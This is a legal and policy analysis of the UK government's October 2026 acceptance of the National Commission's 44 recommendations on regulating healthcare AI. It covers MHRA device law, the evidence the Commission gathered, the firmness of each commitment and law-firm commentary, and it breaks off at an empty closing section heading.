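# Legal and industry analysis of the UK government's October 2026 response on healthcare AI regulation

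## How the UK regulated healthcare AI before October 2026

Healthcare AI is software that uses techniques such as machine learning to help detect disease, guide treatment, run services or write clinical records. The main UK law on these products is medical device law, and the regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). AI was already common in English hospitals when the government announced a review of the rules in September 2025. The announcement, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, said that every stroke unit in England was using AI to help interpret acute brain scans and that half of hospital trusts were deploying it to help diagnose conditions such as lung cancer.

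The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (the Commission) carried out the review and made 44 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October 2026. Acceptance did not by itself change the law, and manufacturers in Great Britain still work under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002.

### The MHRA and the 2002 Regulations

The MHRA, an executive agency of the Department of Health and Social Care, licenses medicines itself but has a less direct role in approving devices. According to the MHRA's *Regulating medical devices in the UK*, the agency designates and monitors the outside organisations that assess devices, registers products, watches the market and can make decisions about a device's marketing and supply. A company can therefore lawfully sell a device without the MHRA having examined how well it works.

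The 2002 Regulations were written to implement three European directives dating from 1990 to 1998. The EU has since replaced those directives with two regulations, which took effect too late to become part of the law of Great Britain after Brexit. Northern Ireland applies them, so a device sold there has to meet EU device rules and carry the EU's CE mark. In England, Scotland and Wales, a company selling diagnostic software in 2026 still has to meet requirements from the 1990s.

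Whether the Regulations apply depends on the product's intended purpose, meaning the use its manufacturer states for it. The MHRA's *Call for Evidence* (2025) explains that AI and other software count as medical devices when they have a medical purpose and fall within the legal definition. Much healthcare AI does not meet these conditions. Ambient voice technology, for example, listens to a consultation and drafts notes for the clinician to check. Some of these products are devices, but according to *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a report by the health technology news site HTN, the MHRA does not regulate a product as a device if its maker intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician's review.

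A product that counts as a device falls into a risk class. For general medical devices, Regulation 7 provides for Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. The class matters mainly because it determines who checks the product before sale.

For most Class I devices, the manufacturer declares that the device conforms to the Regulations, marks it and registers it with the MHRA, with no outside check. Class I devices that are sterile or have a measuring function do need an outside check. For the higher classes, the manufacturer must go to a UK approved body, an organisation that the MHRA designates. The MHRA's *Medical devices how to comply with the legal requirements* sets out that the approved body reviews the clinical and scientific data, the manufacturing processes and the quality management system. It issues a certificate if it finds that the manufacturer complies. The manufacturer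 then puts the UKCA ("UK Conformity Assessed") mark and the approved body's number on the device and registers it. A manufacturer based abroad must also appoint a "UK responsible person" to register the device and deal with the MHRA on its behalf.

Great Britain still accepts the EU's CE mark, and about 90% of devices on its market rely on it, according to Jones Day's *The UK's MHRA Opens Public Consultation on Indefinite CE Mark Recognition* (2026). Under MHRA guidance, acceptance ends on 30 June 2028 or 30 June 2030, depending on the device and the EU law it meets, but in February 2026 the agency began consulting on whether to recognise the mark indefinitely. Any independent assessment of these devices has therefore taken place under EU law, by a body that the MHRA does not supervise, so reforming only the British assessment route would leave much of the market unaffected.

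Once a device is on sale, the manufacturer must monitor its safety and report serious incidents. The government tightened these duties in June 2025. Other laws and bodies cover what device regulation leaves out. For example, data protection law governs the use of patient records, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether a digital technology is useful enough for the NHS to adopt.

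### Why software fits the system badly

The NHS's *UKCA marking requirements for medical devices* gives the general rule that if a device changes after it has gone on the market, the manufacturer must reassess whether it still meets the requirements. This is a modest burden for a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years, but software can need reassessment with every significant release. For example, an approved body might certify one version of a program that marks suspicious shadows on chest scans, using evidence from particular hospitals. If the manufacturer retrained the program on new images six months later and wanted to release the better version, it would have to reassess the program.

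Accuracy can also change without any change to the program. A hospital with older scanners or a different mix of patients may get worse results from the same version than the hospitals that supplied the evidence. Results at a single hospital can also shift as its equipment, patients and working habits change, an effect known as performance drift. The government's stated reason for a review in 2025 was that more factors affect how an AI system performs, over time and across patient groups, than affect how a pill or a piece of hardware performs.

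The Commission reached a similar view. HTN quotes it as saying that existing approaches suited products "easier to reliably assess at a single point in time". The Commission argued that AI models need regular upkeep to stay safe, and that the framework does not make this easy. This gives manufacturers an incentive to leave an ageing model alone, because correcting it means taking on the work of reassessment.

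Class I raises a different problem because its devices may never have been independently assessed. Manufacturers have self-declared many AI-enabled devices as Class I, and the Commission concluded that this limits understanding of their risks and benefits to patients. It thought some might warrant more oversight than self-registration before deployment.

Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that the regulation the agency had inherited rested on four assumptions, and that AI would significantly change all of them. The first was that products take a long time to develop, as medicines do.

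The MHRA published a reform programme for software and AI devices in 2023. By the summer of 2026 it was seeking views on a draft amendment to the 2002 Regulations. The draft would let a manufacturer make planned changes without full recertification if an approved body had agreed to them in advance. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* gave the expected timetable as adoption in December 2026 and entry into force in June 2027, if Parliament approves. The amendment is separate from the Commission's work, so a company planning its next release needs to follow both.

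### The National Commission

The government launched the Commission on 26 September 2025. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* describes it as an "expert, non-statutory advisory body", so it could make recommendations but not rules. Its main task was to advise the MHRA on a new framework for AI in healthcare. In the meantime, it was also to advise on guidance for the most urgent areas of uncertainty, such as ambient voice technology.

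The Commission's remit went beyond device law and beyond getting new tools into the NHS sooner, which ministers had presented as its main purpose. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), which introduced the finished recommendations, listed accountability, transparency, clinical practice and the governance of healthcare organisations among the subjects the Commission had considered.

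Alastair Denniston, a consultant eye doctor in Birmingham and professor of regulatory science, chaired the Commission. He also leads a national centre on the regulation of AI and digital health. The deputy chair was Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, who described that role in the MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026) as making sure people listen to patients and act on what they say. The ten other members at the launch included Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, a health research charity; the lawyer and writer Richard Susskind; a practising GP; and two Americans, one from a hospital group and one from an industry coalition on health AI. The government had said that the Commission would bring in experts from companies "like Google and Microsoft", but the membership list does not identify any of the twelve as an employee of either.

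Four working groups advised this core. Tallon chaired the group for Whitehall departments, and Cathie Sudlow, of the University of Edinburgh, led the one for the devolved authorities of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Hughes led the group on health systems, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, led the one on technology.

Official documents call the Commission independent, and most of its members came from outside government, but the MHRA set it up and supplied its secretariat. Denniston chaired it on the agency's behalf, and the agency's chief executive ran one of the groups feeding into it. The MHRA's *Summary minutes* of the December 2025 meeting tie its purpose to an ambition for Great Britain to be the fastest and safest place to regulate AI and software devices. A body set up this way was likely to produce proposals that the MHRA could tolerate, which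 makes the later acceptance of all 44 less surprising.

### The call for evidence

The Commission's most public work was a call for evidence, a questionnaire open to anyone in the UK or abroad. The MHRA published *Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2025) online on 18 December 2025, and the call closed on 2 February 2026. Respondents ticked boxes on whether the framework needed changing, whether it was sufficient in five areas, how it affected innovation and whether the law on liability was adequate. All questions were optional, and another four invited written answers of up to 500 words.

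The MHRA (2026) counted 761 responses. Among respondents who said whether they were individuals or organisations, 511 (68%) were individuals and 238 (32%) were organisations. Patients, members of the public and healthcare professionals made up 59% of the individuals. Of the organisations that described themselves, 62% did not develop healthcare AI and 16% had a product on the market.

The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages describe only them, not the country, the medical profession or the industry. Patients and the public were the most critical group on several questions, and a larger industry turnout would have lowered some of the totals. The MHRA also reports the differences between groups, which are therefore at least as informative as the totals. The overall figures below appear in a report on the findings by Medical Device Network, a trade publication.

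| Area | All respondents who thought the framework insufficient | Range across the main groups |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and performance standards | 73% | 58–81% |
| Transparency | 71% | 54–83% |
| Post-market surveillance | 65% | 61–68% |
| Data governance and privacy | 61% | 37–82% |
| Clinical evidence | 61% | 57–65% |

In four of the five areas, a majority of every main group thought the framework was insufficient, so a different mix of respondents would not have reversed the result. The exception was data governance, where 82% of patients and the public thought the rules were insufficient, while 48% of industry respondents thought they were sufficient and 37% did not.

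Sixty-five percent of respondents disagreed that the existing rules on post-market surveillance (the manufacturer's duty to collect and act on information about a device in use) were sufficient. Press reports presented this as a demand for more surveillance, which is a fair reading because many respondents asked for continuous monitoring in their written answers. But the tightened surveillance duties had been in force for only six months when the call opened, so few respondents can have had much experience of them.

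HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* reported that 34% of respondents wanted "significant reform" and 35% a "complete overhaul", but these figures cover only patients and the public. In most other groups, between 54% and 59% chose significant reform. Medical Device Network reported that 50% of all respondents wanted substantial revision and 21% a complete overhaul. The difference matters for forecasting the new rules, because the figures for all respondents show much more support for adapting the 2002 framework than for replacing it.

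Respondents who agreed on reform often wanted it for opposite reasons. Asked how the framework affected innovation, 77% of patients and the public called it somewhat or too loose, while 65% of industry respondents called it somewhat or too restrictive. More healthcare professionals chose "loose" than "restrictive" (52% to 37%), while more healthcare providers chose "restrictive" than "loose" (48% to 38%). The wording may have widened the divide a little, because the "too loose" option included the phrase "risks patient safety" and the "too restrictive" option included "stifles innovation".

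The two sides did agree on method. In their written answers, people from all the main groups asked for regulation proportionate to a product's risk and for oversight throughout the product's life. Proportionality is easy to agree on in general terms, but a developer may take it to mean lighter rules for low-risk tools, while a patient may take it to mean stricter rules for dangerous ones.

### Research with the wider public

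The Commission drew on other work, much of it by the Health Foundation, its research partner, to learn the views of people who would never fill in a government questionnaire. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a survey of 8,000 members of the public and 2,000 NHS staff, conducted in August and September 2025. About 55% of the public said that technology improves the quality of care. But the question covered technology in general, so the result is weak evidence of how strictly people want diagnostic programs regulated.

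In March and April 2026, the polling company Ipsos ran a series of three workshops for the Health Foundation with 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff, chosen to broadly reflect the wider population. In deliberative research like this, participants hear from experts, work through real examples and argue about trade-offs before they settle on a view. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports the main result, that participants saw significant potential benefits in healthcare AI but put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption. Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026) published the full findings, together with polling, that September in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care*.

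Seventy-eight people are too few for percentages to mean much, but the workshops provide a check on the call for evidence, which may have drawn responses only from patients who were already worried. The workshop participants, whom Ipsos recruited and who had time to weigh the benefits, took the same position as those patients. Their order of priorities also differed from that of the launch announcement, which put quicker access first.

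The charity coalition National Voices added online workshops for 26 people from groups that consultations often miss: young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability. They too accepted administrative uses more readily than tools that influence diagnosis or treatment. The MHRA (2026) released the evidence on 11 June 2026, highlighting strong support for monitoring products in use and an expectation of rigorous safety checks and human oversight. It also stressed the need to balance tight regulation with moving quickly enough for patients to benefit.

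The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, with an announcement titled *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The government responded less than four weeks later.

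## What the government accepted and what it still has to do

The Commission's report of 10 September 2026 is advice, most of it for the MHRA and health ministers. The MHRA published it as *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework*, with three chapters of reasoning and an annex listing the recommendations. The first chapter covers the regulation of products, the second covers the organisations and people who use them, and the third covers openness towards patients and predictability for developers.

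The government accepted all 44 recommendations in a 42-page policy paper, but its commitments vary widely, from a document with a deadline to an intention to hold talks.

### The 44 recommendations

The opening chapter, "Proportionate lifecycle regulation", contains the proposals that would affect manufacturers most. It starts with which products are medical devices and how much checking each one needs. According to HTN, the Commission wanted an updated definition of a medical device that makes clearer when software falls under the law, and a classification system that considers clinical risk and the device's whole life. It wanted this system to address the "known limitations" of self-declared Class I while staying proportionate for low-risk devices, so it was not asking for every Class I product to move up a class.

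Another group concerns updates. The Commission asked the MHRA for clear ways to manage and authorise changes in advance. It reasoned that finding and checking every change before sale becomes impractical as devices adapt more and depend more on their setting.

For new products, it proposed staged authorisation and wider use of regulatory sandboxes, where companies and regulators test products and rules together. *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* compares staged authorisation to the L-plates on a learner driver's car.

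The Commission wanted more regular reports on how devices perform once they are in use, and a process for manufacturers to report declining accuracy and emerging risks. It also recommended improving the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and professionals tell the MHRA about suspected problems with medicines and devices. Manufacturers that break the law could face fines.

The Commission also treated health equity as part of safety and performance. Under this approach, a program that recognises skin cancer well on pale skin but badly on dark skin has a safety problem for the regulator to consider, even if its average accuracy is high. Denniston and Hughes wrote in the foreword that every recommendation should be read with its effect on everyone in mind.

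The second chapter, "System-wide responsibility and safe management", sets out a model in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators share responsibility. Contracts between manufacturers and providers would record each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments, partly to keep the burden of a deployed product from falling on frontline staff. The Department of Health and Social Care and the other health departments would develop an "AI readiness toolbox", which a hospital could use to judge whether it was ready for a particular product. Providers would share their methods and have access to a collection of other providers' practice. The department would bring together healthcare organisations from the four nations to make sure patients can get redress after substandard care.

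The third chapter, "Trust, transparency and predictability", has recommendations on telling patients when AI plays a part in their care and on involving them in decisions. The public would be able to search for safety information, including adverse incidents, about a particular AI-enabled medical device. Other recommendations cover clearer information for device operators, better warnings about safety concerns and teaching materials on how regulation works. Developers would get predictable ways to talk to regulators early.

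Many of these recommendations give a general aim without settling the details. For example, the government can accept the case for a better classification system without deciding which class a symptom-assessing chatbot belongs in. Companies and patient groups can therefore welcome the same recommendation but disagree when the MHRA proposes rules.

### The government response

When the Commission published its report, the MHRA promised a separate cross-government response on how the government and its partners would "consider and take forward" the recommendations. The MHRA published that response on 6 October as a policy paper, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). It accepts all 44 recommendations, sets out initial delivery priorities, and gives initial next steps for each recommendation, with the detailed plan to follow later.

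There are ten priority areas. The MHRA's accompanying announcement, *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), at first gave the number as nine, but the agency corrected it the same day.

The firmest commitment is on updates. The MHRA is "committed to issue draft guidance by December 2026" on managing changes to AI-enabled medical devices. Anyone can check whether the agency has kept this promise, because it specifies the responsible body, the document and the date. But it covers only a draft, and the announcement gives no date for the final version.

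The MHRA's work on classification "will also begin next year" with a consultation on which AI products count as medical devices and how to sort them into risk classes. The commitment to consult is firm, but it leaves the outcome open and gives no month, so a consultation in December 2027 would satisfy it.

The commitment on staged authorisation is weaker. The Commission recommended that the MHRA introduce it, but the government committed only to "exploring new staged authorisation pathways". The MHRA could study the idea, conclude that it was unworkable and still have met that commitment. It is therefore not a sound basis for a start-up's business plan that depends on an early British launch.

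The commitments that depend on other organisations are even less specific. The government has committed to "working with partners" in the health system so that patients have more say in decisions, can obtain redress more easily and share fairly in the benefits of AI, whatever community they belong to. The announcement gives no date for any of this and no details of what patients seeking redress could do differently.

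The first steps in the October announcement do not include stronger enforcement powers, which were among the Commission's main proposals in September, or the public search tool for safety information. The government accepted both in the policy paper and set out an initial next step for each, so their absence from the announcement suggests lower priority rather than rejection.

The missing dates should come in a full implementation roadmap. The government says it will publish this "by Spring 2027", with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations, and follow it with regular progress updates. The deadline is loose and the roadmap will only be a plan, but it will allow the first full comparison of the government's timetable with the Commission's ambitions.

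Denniston said he was "delighted" and that the government had listened to the Commission and to the more than 12,000 people who shaped its work (Healthcare Today, *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full*, 2026). James Frith, the health innovation minister, called the reforms a "continually-evolving process", which leaves ministers room to revise the plan as the technology changes.

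### What acceptance does in law

Acceptance changes no manufacturer's legal duties by itself, because the government's reply is a statement of policy and does not amend the 2002 Regulations.

The MHRA's explanatory material is consistent with this. On the day of the response, it issued guides for patients, professionals, healthcare providers and industry under the title *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026). It says they set out what the recommendations "could mean in practice", which suggests that the industry guide describes possible changes rather than new obligations.

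If a manufacturer had self-declared an app as Class I and that classification was correct on 5 October, it was still correct on 7 October. The manufacturer could keep selling the app without an outside assessment, but still had to follow the surveillance rules that took effect in June 2025. When the government accepted the Commission's criticism of Class I, it did not suspend the app's registration or start a transition period.

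The government's acceptance also does not permit companies to do anything new. Manufacturers must still have retrained models reassessed, although ministers have agreed that the process should be easier. They cannot sell unfinished products under a staged authorisation, because no such authorisation exists yet.

Guidance explains how the MHRA interprets the law. A manufacturer that ignores it takes a risk, because the MHRA also enforces the law. But the MHRA cannot use guidance to remove a requirement that Parliament has approved or to create an offence. Draft guidance carries less weight than final guidance, because the agency may change it after receiving comments.

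An NHS trust can already make quarterly accuracy figures from a supplier a condition of purchase, without waiting for Parliament or the MHRA. Some manufacturers may therefore encounter the Commission's ideas in tender documents before any of them become law.

### What the recommendations need in order to take effect

The MHRA can carry out some recommendations without new legislation, through guidance and its own working practices. It can explain more clearly which software counts as a medical device, as it has already done for ambient voice technology. It can also meet developers early, produce teaching materials and run more sandbox projects. It could publish more of the safety information it holds, although confidentiality law limits what it can disclose.

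Ministers would need to make regulations to change the legal definition of a device or the risk classes. They would probably do this under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, which lets them amend the 2002 Regulations without a new Act. Their overriding objective must be to safeguard public health, and they must also consider the safety and availability of devices and how attractive the UK is as a place to develop and supply them. They have to consult the public first, and both Houses of Parliament generally need to approve the regulations.

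Compulsory performance reports would probably need the same procedure if they went beyond the current surveillance duties. So would a staged route that let a company sell a device before it met all the existing requirements. Fines may not need a new Act, because the 2021 Act already provides for monetary penalties.

The planned guidance on updates also depends partly on regulations. The draft amendment to the 2002 Regulations, which provides for change control plans (updates agreed in advance), should take effect in June 2027, six months after the deadline for the MHRA's draft guidance. Before the Commission reported, the law firm Mills & Reeve pointed out in *Unlocking safe AI adoption in healthcare* (2026) that any AI reforms would need to "dovetail" with the amended regulations. If the guidance and the regulations used different tests for an acceptable update, a manufacturer could follow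 the guidance and still not comply with the law.

A new Act would be needed only for reforms that go beyond the powers in existing legislation. Examples are a general system for regulating healthcare software that is not a medical device, or a new rule on who pays compensation when AI contributes to an injury. None of the first steps in the October announcement is a bill. On redress, the Commission asked the health department to convene organisations, which the department can do without legislation.

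Most of the second chapter is a matter for NHS policy. Health departments can write a readiness toolbox, and NHS bodies can revise their contracts, governance and training. Health services are devolved, so "UK-wide" delivery requires England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each to act. Otherwise, a trust in Leeds and a health board in Glasgow could have different expectations for the same product. Device law also differs within the UK, because Northern Ireland applies EU rules that British guidance cannot alter.

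Nearly all of this work needs funding. Somebody has to collect performance data from hospitals, check it and act when accuracy falls. A hospital might need new software to record results and a specialist's time to read them, and a toolbox would not provide either. The 2021 Act allows regulations that charge device companies fees, so manufacturers may pay for part of the regulator's extra work.

Changes to classification will probably take years, judging by the pace of earlier reform. The UK has spent recent years reviewing its device laws, as Mills & Reeve noted, and the resulting draft amendment is not expected to take effect until mid-2027. New classes would require a consultation, a decision, drafting and a parliamentary vote, after which manufacturers would probably get time to adjust. The announcement gives no date for any stage after the consultation.

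### Who has to deliver

The MHRA has the largest share of the work. It must write the guidance, run the consultation, develop any staged authorisation and operate the AI Airlock, its regulatory sandbox. It is also completing the amendment to the 2002 Regulations and deciding on the future of CE mark recognition. All of this work needs people who understand both software and device law.

Eight days after the response, the MHRA (2026) published its 2030 Strategy, which covers both medicines and devices. The agency promises to turn scientific and technological innovation into better health outcomes in all four nations. Healthcare Today's *MHRA launches its 2030 Strategy* (2026) reports a commitment to make regulatory frameworks more adaptive and responsive to innovation. That commitment fits the Commission's thinking but is too general to settle any of its recommendations.

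Some of the strategy's other commitments are more specific. *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the MHRA plans to use AI to identify possible safety problems with medicines sooner, to simplify Yellow Card reporting and to make all product information available digitally by 2030. Simpler reporting would help with the Commission's recommendation on Yellow Cards, but it would not help doctors recognise AI errors, and a doctor who never learns that a program missed a tumour cannot report it.

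The strategy also includes plans for a Centre for AI and Digital Health, which could keep scarce specialists together and give developers an obvious place to take their questions. The centre's impact will depend on whether the MHRA recruits new staff for it or just moves existing staff into it.

There is little evidence of extra funding. The October announcement says that the AI Airlock sandbox has secured three years of additional government funding, but does not give the amount. This does not show that the MHRA has the staff to review performance reports from every AI-enabled device on the market, which would be a permanent and much larger task than running the sandbox.

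If the MHRA moved many self-declared products into Class IIa, their manufacturers would need certificates from approved bodies, which assess higher-risk devices. Without enough assessors, manufacturers would have to wait, and some useful low-cost products might leave the market in the meantime. The government can reduce that risk with a long transition, but unassessed products would then stay in use for longer.

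Other bodies have described their part in general terms, with no deadlines or specific products. The Health Research Authority, which protects people's interests in health research, says in *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) that it will continue working with the MHRA to keep regulation and research governance clear and connected. In September the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of health professionals, said it would consider how to build on its existing coordination of them.

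Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, said when the report came out that "the real test" would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely at scale. Her worry is fair, because patients would be little safer if the MHRA met every deadline it has set but hospitals lacked the staff to notice when a program's accuracy declined.

The government has also accepted recommendations in full before. In March 2025 it replied to the Regulatory Horizons Council, a group of independent experts that advises it on regulating new technology. HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025) reports that the government accepted the council's recommendations on AI as a medical device, which covered regulatory capacity among other subjects. In its reply, *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*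 (2025), the government called AI in health critical to its plans for growth and for the NHS.

Eighteen months later, the Commission still found the framework poorly suited to AI, and the government accepted another 44 recommendations. Reforming device law takes longer than eighteen months, and the surveillance rules did tighten in the meantime, but the government accepting every recommendation is a poor guide to when anything will change. This time it has promised a roadmap covering all of them, which will make delays easier to see.

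### Official steps since 6 October

The first action has been on the AI Airlock. The MHRA opened applications for the Airlock's third phase on the day of the response, scheduled a webinar for applicants on 22 October, and planned to choose the first companies in November. This phase focuses on monitoring devices after launch and managing them throughout their working lives, and the MHRA intends to use the results in future guidance and policy. Denniston described the choice of themes as an early sign of the shift the Commission wanted. This is real progress, but it reaches only the companies that take part, and their experience may not resemble that of a small developer with no regulatory staff.

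The 2030 Strategy followed on 14 October. The draft guidance on changes is due next, by December 2026, and the roadmap is due after that.

The table lists the official dates in the October announcement and some signs that would show the work had gone beyond planning.

| Commitments | Official date | Observable sign of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| All 44 recommendations | Roadmap by spring 2027 | The roadmap gives each recommendation a deadline and a responsible body |
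| Definition and classification | Consultation in 2027; none for new rules | Regulations changing the definition or classes come into force |
| Managing updates | Draft guidance by December 2026; none for the final version | Manufacturers release updates under agreed change control plans |
| Staged authorisation | None | The MHRA authorises a first product and publishes the limits on its use |
| Monitoring after launch | First Airlock companies chosen in November 2026; none for wider changes | Manufacturers send regular performance reports, and the MHRA acts on them |
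| Enforcement | None | New penalties are in force and the MHRA uses them |
| Provider readiness and shared responsibility | None | Hospitals use the toolbox, and their contracts state who monitors each product |
| Redress | None | Patients have a published route to follow after substandard care involving AI |
| Transparency | None | Anyone can look up a device and see its reported incidents |

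## How law firms and industry read the response

Law firms began explaining the reforms to clients months before the government responded to the Commission. Gowling WLG and Mills & Reeve, which both advise healthcare and life sciences clients, set out their views in the summer of 2026, after the Commission had published its evidence but before it published its recommendations. Their articles are forecasts, which readers can now check against the official documents of September and October. Industry bodies and suppliers commented at several points from February.

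### Gowling WLG

Gina Bicknell, a partner who co-leads the firm's UK life sciences and healthcare team, argued that the UK was moving towards "a more agile, proportionate and evidence-based approach" to healthcare AI. Bicknell based this on the call for evidence and on a regulatory sandbox for AI in medicines development, which the MHRA had announced in June. The main consequence for medtech companies would be having to show that their products were safe and effective at launch and remained so in use after approval. Bicknell also thought regulators were likely to expect strong governance and openness about how a system works.

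The article discusses sandboxes at length because Bicknell thought AI policy was too often "aspirational" and saw them as a way to learn what works in practice. In the medicines sandbox, biopharma companies can explore models that predict how a drug behaves in the body. Medtech companies have the AI Airlock and a separate London scheme, in which the MHRA works with NHS England and the city's Health Innovation Networks to test AI-enabled devices in real care settings. For healthcare providers, Bicknell pointed to an NHS repository of guidance notes and templates on adopting AI.

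Bicknell advised developers and investors to prioritise preparation and start building governance, evidence and monitoring capabilities straight away. Companies could also use a sandbox to find compliance problems early and influence later rules.

The advice on monitoring has held up well. The third phase of the AI Airlock, which opened on the day of the government response, focuses on monitoring. Manufacturers have also had tighter surveillance duties since June 2025, so improving their monitoring now will be of some use even if new rules arrive late.

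Bicknell's forecast that the UK was heading towards "principles-based regulation" looks less secure. Bicknell described this as regulation that focuses less on measurable end-states and more on the qualities and values behind decisions. The Commission did set out broad aims, but several of its proposals depend on measurement. It asked for more regular reports on how devices perform, and a manufacturer cannot report declining accuracy without measuring it. A change control plan must also state how the manufacturer will test each update. A client who took "principles-based" to mean less measurement would probably prepare for the wrong requirements.

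Bicknell also preferred the UK's reliance on existing regulators to the EU's AI Act, a general law with detailed requirements for AI systems. Bicknell argued that the UK's approach lets the rules keep pace with technology "without waiting for lengthy legislative reform". That is true of guidance and sandboxes, but not of the legal definition of a device or the risk classes.

The article also describes the MHRA as making recommendations to the Commission, but the Commission advised the MHRA. The error matters to clients because the Commission cannot make decisions. A company that wants to influence the 2027 consultation on classification has to persuade the MHRA and ministers.

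### Mills & Reeve

Mills & Reeve took a broader view of the reforms in June 2026 than it had in January. Its *Regulating AI in healthcare* (2026), published on 5 January, described the call for evidence to clients as relating to AI used in medical devices, including software that is a device in its own right. By 22 June the firm was describing a model that covered hospitals and clinicians as well as products. The June article's writer had taken part in the MHRA's stakeholder engagement programme, so the firm had some first-hand knowledge of the discussions.

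The central claim in June was that current systems were "not a good fit" and discouraged the NHS from taking up useful products, with little apparent link to the real risks. Mills & Reeve expected the evidence to lead to a model with five features:

- monitoring throughout a product's life instead of a single approval
- closer scrutiny of higher-risk uses
- a clear and consistent division of responsibility and liability between manufacturers, healthcare organisations and professionals
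- human oversight and clinical judgment
- enough transparency for patients and users to understand an AI system, and for manufacturers to understand regulation and procurement

The list matches the Commission's three chapters well, including the less obvious idea that manufacturers need transparency too. The Commission later asked for predictable ways for developers to talk to regulators. Of the features listed, the government has promised least on responsibility. It accepted the shared-responsibility model, but its first step on redress is to work with partners, which leaves liability law unchanged.

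The list omits stronger enforcement, although *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* presents it as a way for the MHRA to "act decisively" when an AI system falls short. It also omits staged authorisation. A client who relied on the June article alone would have expected more monitoring but might not have thought about fines.

The firm's evidence of frustration with the system is also incomplete. The article quotes a healthcare professional who found the route into the NHS "too restrictive", but more healthcare professionals in the call for evidence thought the framework was too loose than thought it was too restrictive. The complaint may still be fair, because a system can demand too much of some products and too little of others. Mills & Reeve emphasised products that face more obstacles than their risks justify, while the Commission criticised the self-declared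 Class I route, under which some products may have had too little scrutiny. Correcting both problems would help some of the firm's clients and burden others.

For medtech companies, the most useful point in the article is the firm's warning that any AI-specific rules will have to fit the draft changes to device law. For healthcare providers, the firm highlighted training and a better understanding of AI among users. It also said that, alongside the changes in regulation, the NHS would need new ways to give access to patient data, subject to clear governance. Such access would matter to biopharma and other life sciences companies that develop models from health records, and a new device framework would not by itself provide it. The article has no separate advice for these companies.

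Mills & Reeve called the reform "a challenging task for regulators and the NHS". It did not give clients a list of things to do, and it was more restrained than Gowling WLG about the advantages of moving early.

### What "agile, proportionate and lifecycle-based" commits the regulator to

The firms and the government describe the new approach in similar words. Bicknell called it agile and proportionate, and Mills & Reeve called it lifecycle-based and risk-proportionate. In its October announcement, the government called it a "world-leading agile approach to AI device regulation" (quoted in Bone, 2026, *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report*). Jessica Paulsen, the MHRA's deputy director for AI and software, speaks of "a more proportionate, lifecycle-based approach" in *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). "Agile",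 "proportionate" and "lifecycle-based" refer to different things and can conflict.

"Agile" describes how the regulator behaves. An agile MHRA would revise its guidance as technology changes and try out rules in a sandbox before applying them widely. In its 2030 Strategy, the agency aims to set the worldwide benchmark for safety and agility in regulating medtech and AI by the end of the decade, but neither that aim nor the word "agile" commits it to a measurable speed. Agility can also be inconvenient for companies. If guidance changes every year, a developer whose product takes three years to build may have to redesign it halfway through, and an agile regulator can tighten its expectations as quickly as it relaxes them. HTN reported that the Commission wanted "predictable mechanisms" for early contact with regulators, and companies lose predictability if the rules change too often.

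A "proportionate" approach commits the MHRA to setting requirements for each product according to its risk and benefit, which is why classification matters so much. Many low-risk tools may face lighter rules. A product that its manufacturer has placed in Class I but that influences serious clinical decisions could need an outside assessment for the first time. Mills & Reeve's reference to higher-risk uses is helpful because the same language model might draft a clinic letter in one product and suggest a diagnosis in another, and a proportionate system would treat the two differently.

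"Lifecycle-based" means that oversight continues after launch, which commits the regulator to collecting information about products in use and acting on it. This is the most expensive of the adjectives to put into practice, because somebody has to produce that information for as long as the product is on the market.

The combined changes could mean less work for some companies and more for others. Suppose two companies each sell a scan-reading program to 40 hospitals. The first releases four improved versions a year, each of which may now need reassessment. With a change control plan, it could agree the changes once and release them after the agreed tests. This might save a great deal of work, even if the company also had to gather performance results from all 40 hospitals. The second company updates its program once every three years. It would have to gather the same results but would avoid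 very few reassessments, so the reform would probably increase its costs.

The amount of work for hospitals would matter as well. To check a program's accuracy, a hospital has to compare the program's findings with patients' confirmed diagnoses, which may take months to establish. If the MHRA asked for such results on every product, even low-risk ones, the system would be lifecycle-based but not proportionate. If it exempted every low-risk product, it might never discover that a manufacturer had underestimated a product's risk. Sampling could be a reasonable compromise, with frequent reports on dangerous uses and occasional checks on the rest, but the government has not yet said what anyone would have to report or how often.

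Staged authorisation would also defer some of the work. A start-up could reach its first patients sooner, under tight limits, but would then have to collect real-world evidence to have the limits lifted. This would suit a company with a good product and little money for trials. It would work badly for a company whose first hospitals could not supply usable data, because it might stay at the first stage indefinitely.

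### Adaptation or overhaul

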